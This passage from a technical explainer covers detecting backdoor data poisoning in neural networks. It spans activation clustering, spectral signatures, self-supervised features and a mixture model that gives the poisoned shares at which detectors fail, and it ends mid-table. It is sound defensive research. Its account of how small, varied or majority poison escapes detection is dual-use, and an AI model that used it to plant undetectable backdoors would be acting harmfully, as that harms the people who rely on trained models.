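$$\text{GSNR} = \frac{(\mathbb{E}[g])^2}{\mathrm{Var}[g]}.$$

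Gradient agreement is high when most samples' gradients would change the weights in a similar way and low when they cancel out. Averaged over all weights, it was much higher for poisoned samples than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength tested, particularly early in training. Poisoned samples also had larger gradients. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, however, there were too few poisoned samples to dominate the changes to the network, even though their gradients agreed.

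This comparison is only weak evidence that the network builds a common response to the trigger, because the poisoned samples all have the same label, while the clean samples have ten different labels and would differ more from one another in any case. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the shared label. Comparing the poisoned samples with clean samples of a single class would show how much the trigger adds. They measured this only for Blended on CIFAR-10, not for BadNets, where it could have helped to explain the slow learning.

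In the same study, Wu and colleagues took a set of images, half of them poisoned, and found which ones activated each neuron most strongly. For each layer, they recorded the highest share of poisoned images among any single neuron's top images. Networks with higher shares across their layers also had higher attack success. In VGG19, which lacks the shortcut connections of more recent networks, the share varied a lot and was sometimes low even in late layers. A network's design therefore seems to affect how much it amplifies a trigger.

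### Clustering the raw pixels

If training creates the separation, poisoned samples should be harder to find in the raw images than in the network's activations. Chen and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They reduced each image to ten numbers and split each class into two clusters, then did the same with the activations of the last hidden layer.

The results were scored by accuracy and F1. The F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision, the share of flagged images that are poisoned, and $R$ is recall, another name for the true positive rate. The table also gives the average scores expected from tossing a coin for each image.

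| Poisoned share of each class | Raw pixels: accuracy | Raw pixels: F1 | Coin toss: accuracy | Coin toss: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.6% | 15.8% | 50% | 17% |
| 33% | 90.8% | 86.4% | 50% | 40% |

At 10% poison, clustering the raw pixels had an F1 score no better than flagging each sample by coin toss. Flagging nothing would have been 90% accurate. Clustering the activations scored nearly 100% on both F1 and accuracy at both poison levels tested.

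The results behind this average differ widely between digits. For images labelled 1, 5, 6 or 7, the F1 score was below 1%, so the cluster treated as poison contained almost none of the poison. For images labelled 0, accuracy was 79.2% and F1 was 48.6%, which imply that the cluster treated as poison held about 98% of the poison, but that two thirds of the cluster was clean. The poisoned images, which were really 9s, resembled each other in their pixels, but this method could not distinguish them from many of the clean zeros.

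The result at 33% poisoning complicates the argument, because the raw pixels were enough to find most of the poisoned images. Handwritten digits are simple images, and a third of the images with each label actually showed a different digit. The pixels therefore already separated the two groups in part, and the network separated them much more cleanly.

In a stronger test, Tran and colleagues compared 5,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs with 500 poisoned ones, about 9% of the total. The clean images varied so much that the two sets overlapped in the raw pixels, but the sets separated clearly in the network's representations along the direction of greatest variation. The sets still overlapped in the raw pixels with augmentation turned off, so shifts and flips of the trigger weren't hiding it.

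Even in the representations, clean and poisoned images were visibly separated only along the right direction. They overlapped substantially along a random direction and in the length of their representation vectors. A defender therefore needs a method that finds the separating direction without knowing the trigger.

### Features learned without labels

A network learns to detect the trigger because the trigger predicts the false label. A network that learns its features without labels should therefore be much less likely to group the poisoned samples separately.

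In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained two networks on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 images. One learned from the labels as usual. The other used SimCLR, a self-supervised method that learns from the images without using their labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it, then trains the network to give the two copies similar representations and to keep them apart from those of other images.

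The poisoned images formed a separate cluster when the network was trained with labels, but lay close to clean images of their true class when it was trained without them. This held for both BadNets and a clean-label attack. Clean-label poison has no separate source class, so source features can't explain its cluster in the network trained with labels. The trigger must be enough to create that cluster, perhaps together with the small perturbations this attack adds.

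These results come from t-SNE plots, which draw high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The distances between clusters in these plots mean little. For the labelled network, Huang and colleagues plotted all the poisoned images but only 10% of the clean ones, so the poison looks ten times as common as it was. For the self-supervised network, they plotted 30% of the poisoned images and 10% of the clean ones.

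The measurements are more convincing than the plots. Huang and colleagues froze the self-supervised features and trained only the final layers on all the labels, including the false ones. Attack success was between 5% and 12% for four attacks, compared with 98% to 100% after ordinary training. The final layers couldn't reliably learn the backdoor even with the false labels, which suggests that the features carried little usable information about the trigger. The features were also less useful in general, as clean accuracy fell from about 94% to 82%.

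Wang, Karami and colleagues compared each training image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in self-supervised features. In a test with 1,000 poisoned images, the most common label among the neighbours differed from the image's own label for 97% of the poisoned images and 11% of the clean ones. With features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, the labels differed for 78% of the clean images. Training without labels therefore places images with others of their true class only if the features it produces reflect what the images show.

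SimCLR removes the labels, but its heavy augmentation also damages the trigger, as Huang and colleagues point out. Either change could contribute to the contrast between the two kinds of training, and these experiments don't separate their effects.

Poisoned samples can form a group even without class labels. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that poisoned images with a shared patch form a tight cluster, far from the clean data, in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. Captions can play the same role as labels because an attacker who writes false captions makes the trigger a good predictor of the text. The important condition is probably that the attacker can falsify the training signal, whether it is a class label or a caption.

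### Honest errors and natural subclasses

Clean data can also contain samples that stand out from the rest of their class, most obviously accidental labelling errors. An ordinary stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign has no trigger to shift its representation, so the left side of the inequality above is close to zero and can't reach $2\tau$. The network memorises different details to fit each wrong label, so it has no common feature to amplify.

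Honest labelling errors could still form a loose group. Cheetahs labelled as tigers would lie near the other cheetahs, much as poison can lie near its source class. By this argument, honest errors should separate less clearly than poison because they have no trigger, but Huang and colleagues plotted only poisoned and clean images, so their plots don't test this. In self-supervised features, the difference between poison and honest errors largely disappears, and Huang and colleagues treat poison at that stage as ordinary label noise.

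A correctly labelled class can also contain natural subclasses. For example, a class of warning signs may include pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights. Chen and colleagues argue that such variety shouldn't confuse a defender much, because the network never had to learn the differences within a class. They tested this by merging 7s, 8s and 9s into one class. The three digits lay much closer to each other than to the poisoned images, and splitting the class into two clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy. The same method made no errors on a varied class of warning signs poisoned with stop signs and speed limit signs.

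The argument holds only if training ignores the differences within the class. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied a speech model that learns several tasks at once: transcribing a recording and identifying the speaker's gender, age and emotion. They poisoned one task at a time, using a typewriter click as the trigger, and divided the target class's samples into two clusters.

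Two clusters were not enough to isolate the poison in every task. For transcription, age and emotion, they followed the speaker's gender, which the model had also learned to recognise. In the age task, one cluster was 98% male and only 35% poisoned. When Fortier and colleagues used four clusters, a single cluster captured the poison in every task. The other clusters reflected other things the model had learned. In the emotion task, 84% of one cluster consisted of recordings of the same sentence, "It's eleven o'clock". The researchers chose four by trial and error, already knowing which samples were poisoned, which a defender would not know.

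## How many poisoned samples it takes to make the group separable

In the speech model, two clusters probably followed the speakers' gender because gender spread the recordings out more than the poison did. Whether a method finds the poison depends on how far the poisoned samples lie from the clean ones, how much the clean samples vary, and what share of the class is poisoned. A simple model connecting these three quantities shows that a defender can miss a distinct poisoned group because it is too small, or mistake a very large one for the clean data.

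### A class as a mixture of two groups

Among the training samples that carry the target label, a share $1-\varepsilon$ is clean and a share $\varepsilon$ is poisoned. Each sample is represented by a vector of $d$ numbers. The clean representations have mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, and the poisoned ones have mean $\mu_p$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_p$. For a set of vectors with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the variance in the direction of a vector $v$ of length 1 is $v^\top \Sigma v$. Let $\Delta = \mu_p - \mu_c$, and let $\delta$ be its length.

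The mean of the whole class is $\mu = \mu_c + \varepsilon\Delta$. The clean mean therefore lies a distance $\varepsilon\delta$ from the class mean, and the poisoned mean lies $(1-\varepsilon)\delta$ away on the other side. The covariance of the whole class combines the variation inside each group with the variation between the two means:

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_c + \varepsilon\Sigma_p + \big[(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2\big]\Delta\Delta^\top$$

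$$\phantom{\Sigma} = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_c + \varepsilon\Sigma_p + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The last term, which is due to the poison, adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$ along $\Delta$ and none perpendicular to it. This variance is about $0.01\delta^2$ when 1% of the class is poisoned and $0.09\delta^2$ when 10% is, and it peaks at $0.25\delta^2$ when half is poisoned.

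Measurements by Tran and colleagues can be used to check the model. In one experiment, adding poisoned planes to the bird class shifted its mean representation by 6.19, which the model equates with $\varepsilon\delta$. If 500 planes joined 5,000 birds, $\varepsilon$ is 9.1%, $\delta$ is about 68, and the mixture term should add about 384 to the variance. The measured variance along the widest direction rose from 285 to 473. The second-widest direction then had a variance of 265, close to that of the old widest one. The poison therefore seems to have created a new widest direction, with the mixture term supplying about four fifths of its variance. For cars labelled as cats, the same calculation gives a mixture term of 539 out of a measured variance of 645. Tran and colleagues also used 250 poisoned images, but that amount doesn't fit the bird result, because the mixture term would then exceed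 the measured 473.

### The lemma of Tran, Li and Mądry

Tran and colleagues' spectral detection method scores each sample by its distance from the class mean along the direction in which the class varies most. They call the two groups separable if, for some cut-off, less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples score above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples score below it, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned fraction of the class. This definition is fairly lenient, since with 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned samples it allows up to 238 false alarms and 11 misses.

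Let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The lemma states that for $\varepsilon$ below one half, the groups are separable if

$$\delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof first shows that the widest direction, $v$, roughly follows $\Delta$. The variance along $v$ is at least as large as the variance along $\Delta$, so it is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$. It is also at most $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(v\cdot\Delta)^2$. Combining the two gives

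$$(v\cdot\Delta)^2 \ge \delta^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Under the lemma's condition, the right-hand side is at least $\tfrac{2}{3}\delta^2$, so the two means lie at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart along $v$.

The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of each group lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from that group's mean along $v$. If the two means are at least twice that distance apart, a cut halfway between them misplaces at most a share $\varepsilon$ of each group.

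However, the score measures distance from the class mean on either side, and both groups have some distance from it. The clean mean lies $\varepsilon|v\cdot\Delta|$ away and the poisoned mean $(1-\varepsilon)|v\cdot\Delta|$ away, so their distances differ by only $(1-2\varepsilon)|v\cdot\Delta|$. The printed proof omits the factor $1-2\varepsilon$. With the factor restored, the same argument requires

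$$\delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

| Poisoned share of the class ($\varepsilon$) | $\delta$ required by the printed lemma | $\delta$ required with the factor restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.5σ | 25.0σ |
| 5% | 11.0σ | 12.2σ |
| 10% | 7.7σ | 9.7σ |
| 16.7% | 6.0σ | 9.0σ |
| 33.3% | 4.2σ | 12.7σ |

The correction hardly matters when a small fraction of the class is poisoned, but it reverses the trend at large fractions. The corrected requirement falls until a sixth of the class is poisoned, then rises, becoming infinite at one half.

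A small example shows that the printed condition fails when a third of the samples are poisoned. All the samples lie on a line, with the class mean at zero. Two thirds of the clean samples lie at −0.71σ and the rest at −2.83σ. A third of the poisoned samples lie at 1.41σ and the rest at 3.54σ. Each group has variance $\sigma^2$, and the means are 4.2σ apart, as the lemma requires. A cut at zero separates the groups perfectly, but no cut-off on the distance from zero achieves the separation stated in the lemma. A cut-off that flags less than a third of the clean samples must be at least 2.83σ, and it then misses a third of the poisoned samples.

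Tran and colleagues also give a version for a finite training set, in which the defender has to estimate the mean and the widest direction from $n$ samples. It requires $\varepsilon$ below one quarter, $\delta^2 \ge 10\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ and

$$n \ge C\,\frac{d\log n}{\varepsilon}$$

for some constant $C$. No sample may lie more than a fixed multiple of the typical distance from its group's mean. Separation then succeeds with a probability of at least 90%. At $\varepsilon$ = 5%, the required distance is 14.1σ. This version relies on the original lemma, so the missing factor affects it too.

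### Why smaller separations can be enough

The lemma guarantees separation above a certain distance but doesn't rule it out below that distance. Much of the distance comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which has to hold for every possible distribution. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least 95% of samples lie within 4.5 standard deviations of their mean, whereas for a bell curve, 95% lie within 2. For 99%, the figures are 10 and 2.6.

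The measured distances were well below the 8.1 standard deviations that the printed lemma requires at this share of poison. In the bird experiment, $\delta$ was about 4.0 times the standard deviation along the clean class's widest direction, and in the cat experiment 5.6 times. Yet in 18 runs with 500 poisoned images on the same type of network, the method of Tran and colleagues never left more than seven of them in the data.

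*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger theorem by assuming that clean and poisoned representations are normally distributed and that the poisoned ones vary less. The defender first estimates the clean covariance with a method that tolerates some poison, then rescales the data so that the clean samples vary about equally in all directions. The filter removes most of the poison if the rescaled distance between the clean and poisoned means is at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)+\xi}$, where $\xi < 1$ limits the variance of the poison relative to that of the clean data.

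This requirement grows much more slowly as the poison gets rarer. When the poisoned fraction falls from 5% to 1%, $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ rises by a factor of 2.2 but $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ by only 1.2. However, the theorem needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ samples, which for 64 dimensions and 5% poison is about 33 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. It shows that the $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ rule isn't a fundamental limit, but it gives no guarantee for a class of 5,000 images.

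### When the widest direction misses the poison

Rescaling matters because the widest direction of a class need not have anything to do with the poison. Suppose the clean samples have variance $\sigma^2$ along $\Delta$ but a larger variance $\lambda$ along some direction at right angles to it, and the poisoned samples vary in the same way. The direction of the poison becomes the widest only if

$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2 > \lambda.$$

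With $\delta = 4\sigma$ and $\lambda = 4\sigma^2$, this requires more than 25% poison, or 1,667 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones. Below that, the widest direction shows only ordinary variation among clean samples. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this often happens in real networks, where the direction separating the poison tends to have low variance. In one of its attacks, scoring along the widest direction failed with 64 to 256 poisoned images per 5,000 clean ones and worked with 512 or more.

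Even if the clean samples vary equally in all directions, chance variation can hide a small poisoned group. In *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) apply the same mixture model to input gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each pixel. They prove that the direction of greatest variance matches the poison's direction for any positive $\varepsilon$. This result holds for the true distribution, but a defender has only a sample from it, and when there are many dimensions and few samples, some directions seem to have high variance by chance.

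*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates this with simulated data of 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions, where one direction has extra variance and the rest is noise. When the extra variance is 1.5 times the noise variance, that direction stands out in the sample. At 0.5 times, the sample's variances look the same as those of pure noise. According to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), the direction of greatest variance in the sample carries information about the true one only if the extra variance exceeds $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the noise variance, where $\gamma = d/n$ is the ratio of dimensions to samples. Below this threshold, the overlap between the two directions shrinks to zero as $d$ and $n$ grow together.

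In the mixture model, the extra variance is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$, so the poison has to satisfy

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2} > \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The networks that Hayase and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 have representations of 4,096 numbers, almost as many as the 5,000 clean images in each class. With $\delta = 4\sigma$, the threshold is then about 5.8%, or 310 poisoned images. With 64 numbers, it is about 0.7%, or 36 images. Reducing the number of dimensions can therefore help a defender a great deal, if the reduction keeps the direction of the poison. These figures are approximate, because the theory assumes normally distributed data with equal noise in every direction, and they mark only the point where the poison's direction becomes detectable at all.

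### When k-means with two clusters finds the poison

Ordinary variation among samples can also prevent clustering from isolating the poison. The k-means method chooses a fixed number of centres and assigns each sample to the nearest one, aiming to minimise the squared error, which is the total squared distance between samples and their assigned centres. With two clusters, k-means isolates the poison only if doing so reduces the squared error more than any other split. Comparing two candidate splits gives an approximate condition for this. The condition is a simple derivation from the mixture model, not a published theorem.

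Splitting the class into clean and poisoned samples removes the variation between the two means, which reduces the squared error per sample by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$.

The alternative is to ignore the poison and cut the class in half along its widest direction, again at right angles to $\Delta$ and with variance $\lambda$. If the samples follow a bell curve in that direction, the mean of each half lies $\sqrt{2\lambda/\pi}$ from the centre, so the cut reduces the squared error per sample by $2\lambda/\pi$. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, prove that this is the largest reduction any two-way split of a single normal distribution can achieve. Isolating the poison is the better of the two splits only if

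$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2 > \frac{2\lambda}{\pi}.$$

Solving for the smaller share gives the threshold

$$\varepsilon > \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\sqrt{1-\frac{8\lambda}{\pi\delta^2}}\right).$$

If $\delta$ is less than about $1.6\sqrt{\lambda}$, no number of poisoned samples makes the group separable. The table gives the threshold for other distances and the number of poisoned images that must be added to 5,000 clean ones to reach it. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance in every direction except the one with the largest variance.

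| Distance between the means ($\delta$) | Threshold if $\lambda = \sigma^2$ | Threshold if $\lambda = 4\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 4.2% (217 images) | 20% (1,239 images) |
| 6σ | 1.8% (92 images) | 7.7% (415 images) |
| 8σ | 1.0% (51 images) | 4.2% (217 images) |

Doubling the clean class's standard deviation in one direction raises the threshold from 217 images to 1,239 when $\delta = 4\sigma$. A varied class can therefore hide several times as much poison as a uniform one, even if the poison is equally far from the clean mean in both.

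Below the threshold, k-means still returns two clusters. Chan and Ong expect it to split a clean class almost equally, and a class with too little poison would look much the same. If the line between the two cluster centres is perpendicular to $\Delta$, each cluster receives about half of the poison.

The threshold is best read as a minimum, because the clusters don't become clean as soon as the poison exceeds it. K-means can also produce a split that lies between the two candidates. For two bell-shaped groups 4σ apart that vary equally in all directions, the best cut at 4.2% poison is only about half a σ from the clean centre. The smaller cluster then contains nearly all the poison but also almost a third of the clean samples, so only about 12% of it is poisoned. At 10% poison, the best cut is further out, and the smaller cluster contains about 5% of the clean samples, so roughly 70% of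 it is poisoned.

Chance variation further raises the minimum number of poisoned samples when there are many dimensions. In a large set of samples of pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance along the widest direction is close to $(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2\sigma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples, according to *Mathematics of Data Science*. With 5,000 samples of 4,096 numbers, that is $3.6\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$, so clustering is more likely to cut the class in half along that direction. But the minimum rises by less than the formula suggests, because chance also moves the clean and poisoned means further apart.

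The bird experiment meets the condition. Isolating the planes would have reduced the squared error per sample by about 384, compared with about 182 for halving the birds along their widest direction.

### Other results with the same square root

For small $\varepsilon$, the k-means condition requires a distance that grows as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, just as the lemma does. Cutting the amount of poison to a quarter doubles the distance needed. Li and Cao (2026), in *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering*, obtain the same rule by a different route, without assuming bell curves. They suppose that every sample lies within a distance $D$ of its group's centre. They then consider any split that puts $m$ samples in the wrong cluster. These mistakes raise the squared error by at least $m\varepsilon(\delta-2D)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of the smaller group, and save at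 most $4mD^2$. The correct split is therefore the best one whenever

$$\frac{\delta}{D} > 2 + \frac{2}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}.$$

This gives 10.9 at 5% and 5.5 at one third. These numbers are similar to the lemma's, but $D$ is the distance to the farthest sample, which is much larger than $\sigma$ when the representation has many dimensions. The guarantee therefore has a much stricter requirement, but it ensures a split with no errors. Li and Cao also construct arrangements of points showing that the $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

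*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives a similar rule for mixtures of several groups. Its algorithm clusters the samples accurately if the means are at least about $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$ apart, up to constants and logarithms, where $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group. This holds even if an adversary adds further points. A defender who assumes nothing about the shape of the groups should therefore expect any of these methods to need a larger separation when the amount of poison is small.

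### Why outlier scores fail near one half

The two kinds of method part ways when the poison makes up a large share of the class. Suppose that both groups have variance $\sigma^2$ along $\Delta$ and that the defender has found this direction exactly. A sample's squared score is its squared distance from the class mean along $\Delta$. Its expected value is

$$\text{clean: } \sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2\delta^2, \qquad \text{poisoned: } \sigma^2 + (1-\varepsilon)^2\delta^2.$$

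The poisoned samples exceed the clean ones by

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big]\delta^2 = (1-2\varepsilon)\delta^2.$$

This is also derived from the simple model, and it includes the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ that the printed proof of the lemma omits. As the proportion of poisoned samples grows, the class mean moves towards them, so their scores fall and the clean samples' scores rise. The table shows this effect for $\delta = 4\sigma$.

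| Poisoned share of the class ($\varepsilon$) | Variance added along $\Delta$ | Expected squared score, clean | Expected squared score, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.76σ² | 1.04σ² | 15.4σ² |
| 10% | 1.44σ² | 1.16σ² | 14.0σ² |
| 33.3% | 3.56σ² | 2.78σ² | 8.11σ² |
| 50% | 4.00σ² | 5.00σ² | 5.00σ² |
| 66.7% | 3.56σ² | 8.11σ² | 2.78σ² |

Poison affects the covariance most when it makes up 50% of the samples, but at that point the average score no longer distinguishes the two groups. If the groups are mirror images of each other, their scores have the same distribution and the AUROC is 0.5. Above 50%, the clean samples become the outliers, and a defender who discards the highest-scoring samples mostly throws away clean data. The exact fraction at which the average scores are equal depends on how much each group varies. For example, it falls to about 48% if the poisoned samples have half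 the variance of the clean ones.

A class can reach this point even when the overall poisoning rate is low. In a balanced dataset of a hundred classes, a rate of 1% is enough.

Clustering can still separate the groups when half the samples are poisoned. In the example with $\delta = 4\sigma$ and $\lambda = \sigma^2$, splitting the poisoned samples from the clean ones reduces the squared error by 4σ² per sample, compared with 0.64σ² for the alternative. But the two clusters are then equally large, so size can't be used to identify the poisoned one. If more than half the samples are poisoned, a rule that discards the smaller cluster would remove the clean samples.

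No algorithm can remove this ambiguity if the defender has only the representations of the class. Charikar and colleagues point out that when half the data is false, the real and false samples can have identical distributions apart from a shift, so nothing in the data indicates which is real. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) describes the same problem for mostly corrupted data, where recovering the true answer is generally impossible. An algorithm can still produce a short list of candidate answers that includes a good one. Charikar and colleagues show that a small set of verified samples is enough to choose from the list, and that the number required grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. For two well-separated clusters, a handful of images known to be clean would be enough, but a defender under Dey and Islam's stricter conditions has no such images.

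## Activation clustering, step by step

Chen and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, published activation clustering in 2018. They designed it for a defender who has no verified images, and knew of no earlier method that could find backdoor poison without trusted data. The method uses k-means to split each class into two clusters, then tests whether either cluster is poison. The second step is the hard part, because k-means returns two clusters even for a class with no poison.

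### From the training set to two clusters per class

The method has six steps:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data, including any poison. The network has to learn the backdoor first, because training is what separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones.
2. Run every training sample through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer. On handwritten digits, detection improved when Chen and colleagues used this layer alone. They suggest that earlier layers respond to low-level features, which mostly add noise.
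3. Group the activations by label. Clustering all the classes together would mostly recover the classes themselves.
4. Reduce each sample's activations to ten numbers by independent component analysis (ICA).
5. Divide each class into two clusters with k-means.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

Step 3 is slightly ambiguous. Chen and colleagues group the samples by label in their text, but by the class the network predicts in their pseudocode. The two groupings are the same wherever the network has fitted the training data. But if the network failed to learn a poisoned sample, it probably still predicts the source class. The pseudocode would then compare that sample with clean samples from the source class and probably miss it. Tamang's more recent version of the method groups by label.

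The activations are reduced to ten numbers because k-means relies on distances, and near and far points end up at similar distances as the number of dimensions grows. Six, ten and fourteen components gave roughly equal results. ICA, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently, worked better than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance.

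Chen and colleagues don't explain this advantage, but it may come from rescaling. FastICA, a common algorithm for ICA, first keeps the directions with the most variance, as PCA does, and then scales them to equal variance. After that it only rotates the axes, which preserves distances and so can't affect k-means.

The mixture model from the previous section gives an idea of what rescaling does. Once every direction has a variance of 1, cutting the class in half along a direction unrelated to the poison reduces the squared error per sample by $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. Let

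$$x = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each group along the line between the two means. Isolating the poison reduces the squared error by $x/(1+x)$, which is the larger saving if $x > 1.75$. The clean samples' largest variance, $\lambda$, has dropped out of the condition. With $\delta = 4\sigma$, the poison has to exceed 12.5% of the class. Without rescaling, the threshold was 4.2% for a uniform class and 20% for a more varied one, so rescaling helps with varied classes but makes the method less sensitive in uniform ones. It can't help at all if the poison's direction isn't among the ten that FastICA keeps.

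K-means assigns each sample to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Two clusters suit a class with one clean group and one poisoned group. Chen and colleagues also tried methods that find dense regions, fit bell-shaped groups or use typical samples as centres, but found k-means the most effective in speed and accuracy.

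### How well the clusters matched the poison

In the main experiment, on the MNIST handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues inverted a few pixels in the corner of each poisoned image and labelled it as the next digit. A 4 was labelled "5" and a 9 was labelled "0", so every class contained poisoned images. The classifier was a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering separated poisoned from clean images with an average accuracy of 99.97% and an F1 score of 99.96%. Results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical.

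The published figures for 10% poisoning are slightly inconsistent. For images labelled 0, accuracy was 99.89% and F1 was 99.83%, but if a tenth of the class was poisoned, that accuracy would limit F1 to about 99.45%. The two figures are consistent with a class that is about a third poisoned, so they may come from the 33% experiment. The evidence at 15% doesn't depend on these figures, since the cluster sizes there match the amount of poison.

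The second dataset was LISA, a collection of traffic-sign images cut from video taken from a moving car, which Chen and colleagues merged into five classes. In their version of the stop-sign attack, clustering made no errors at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%.

Chen and colleagues also ran an initial test on text, using a network that classifies Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. They added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to the end of some positive reviews, labelled these as negative and added them to the training set. Clustering again made no errors. They report that 10% of the negative class was poisoned, but the two clusters held 4,798 and 479 reviews, so the poisoned share was 9.1%. The 10% figure is the number of poisoned reviews divided by the number of clean negative reviews.

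If the poison comes from several source classes, k-means could also fail by separating one source from another and leaving some of the poison with the clean samples. This didn't happen when Chen and colleagues labelled 7s, 8s and 9s as 0. Accuracy was 99.97% and F1 was 99.9%, about the same as when the network had learned the three digits as a single class. It also didn't happen with the warning signs described earlier, where the poison came from two classes. The shared trigger probably kept the sources in one cluster.

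All of these triggers were easy to see, and the images were small. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) report in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that k-means can also separate poisoned from clean CIFAR-10 images perfectly when the trigger is perceptible. They cite later work in which the two groups often did not separate when the trigger was subtler, such as a change to a single pixel.

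### Three ways to judge a cluster

A split is useful only if the defender can tell whether it separates clean samples from poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues proposed three rules for deciding this, and their results for the digit 0 illustrate all three. They clustered the images labelled 0 for two networks, one trained on clean data and the other on data in which 15% of these images were really 9s with the trigger.

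**Relative size.** The simplest rule compares the sizes of the two clusters. A small cluster is suspicious because k-means tends to split a clean class almost equally, as *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) also notes. If $|C|$ is the number of samples in a cluster, $n$ the number in the class, and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ the largest share that the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned, the cluster counts as poison when

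$$\frac{|C|}{n} \le \varepsilon_{\max}.$$

The poisoned zeros split 85% to 15%, which exactly matches the proportion of poison, and the clean zeros split 47% to 53%. Any threshold between 15% and 47% for the smaller cluster's share classifies both sets correctly.

**Silhouette score.** This score measures how well two clusters describe the data. CheckAtlas' *Silhouette Clustering Metric Analysis* sets out the definition, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw published in 1987. For a sample $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other samples in its cluster, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the samples in the other cluster. Then

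$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\big(a(i),\,b(i)\big)}.$$

Each sample's value lies between −1 and 1, and the score for the class is the average over its samples. A score near zero means samples are hardly closer to their own cluster than to the other, so the split is probably arbitrary. If the score is above a threshold, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for a defender with no clean data to calibrate it. The zeros scored 0.21 when poisoned and 0.08 when clean. A single sample with a value of 0.21 would be on average 21% closer to its own cluster than to the other, so even the poisoned class isn't split into two tight, distant groups.

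**Exclusionary reclassification.** Here the defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the removed samples. A network that has never seen the poison should recognise a triggered 9 as a 9. Let $n_{\text{label}}$ be the number of removed samples that the new network assigns to the label they carried, and $n_{\text{other}}$ the number it assigns to the most common other class. The score is

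$$\frac{n_{\text{label}}}{n_{\text{other}}},$$

and the cluster counts as poison if the score is below a threshold, which is 1 by default. The most common other class is then the likely source class. When Chen and colleagues removed the poisoned cluster of zeros, the new network classified 1% of it as 0 and 90% as 9, for a score of 0.01. A cluster from the clean class scored 15.18, with 96% of its images classified as 0.

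That last score is too low for the percentage. If the new network assigned 96% of the images to the label, it could have assigned at most about 4% to any other class, and the score would be above 20. The mismatch is larger for the clean warning signs, which have a reported score of 5.83 although the new network classified 100% of the removed signs as warning signs. Chen and colleagues may have taken the scores and the percentages from different runs. None of these discrepancies changes a verdict, because the reported scores and those implied by the percentages are all far above 1.

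### The rules on ten classes

In the workshop version, Chen and colleagues report results for ten classes, each with and without poison. The poisoned share was 15% for most classes, 30% for the warning signs and about 9% for the film reviews.

| Class | Smaller cluster: poisoned | Smaller cluster: clean | Silhouette: poisoned | Silhouette: clean | Reclassification score: poisoned | Reclassification score: clean |
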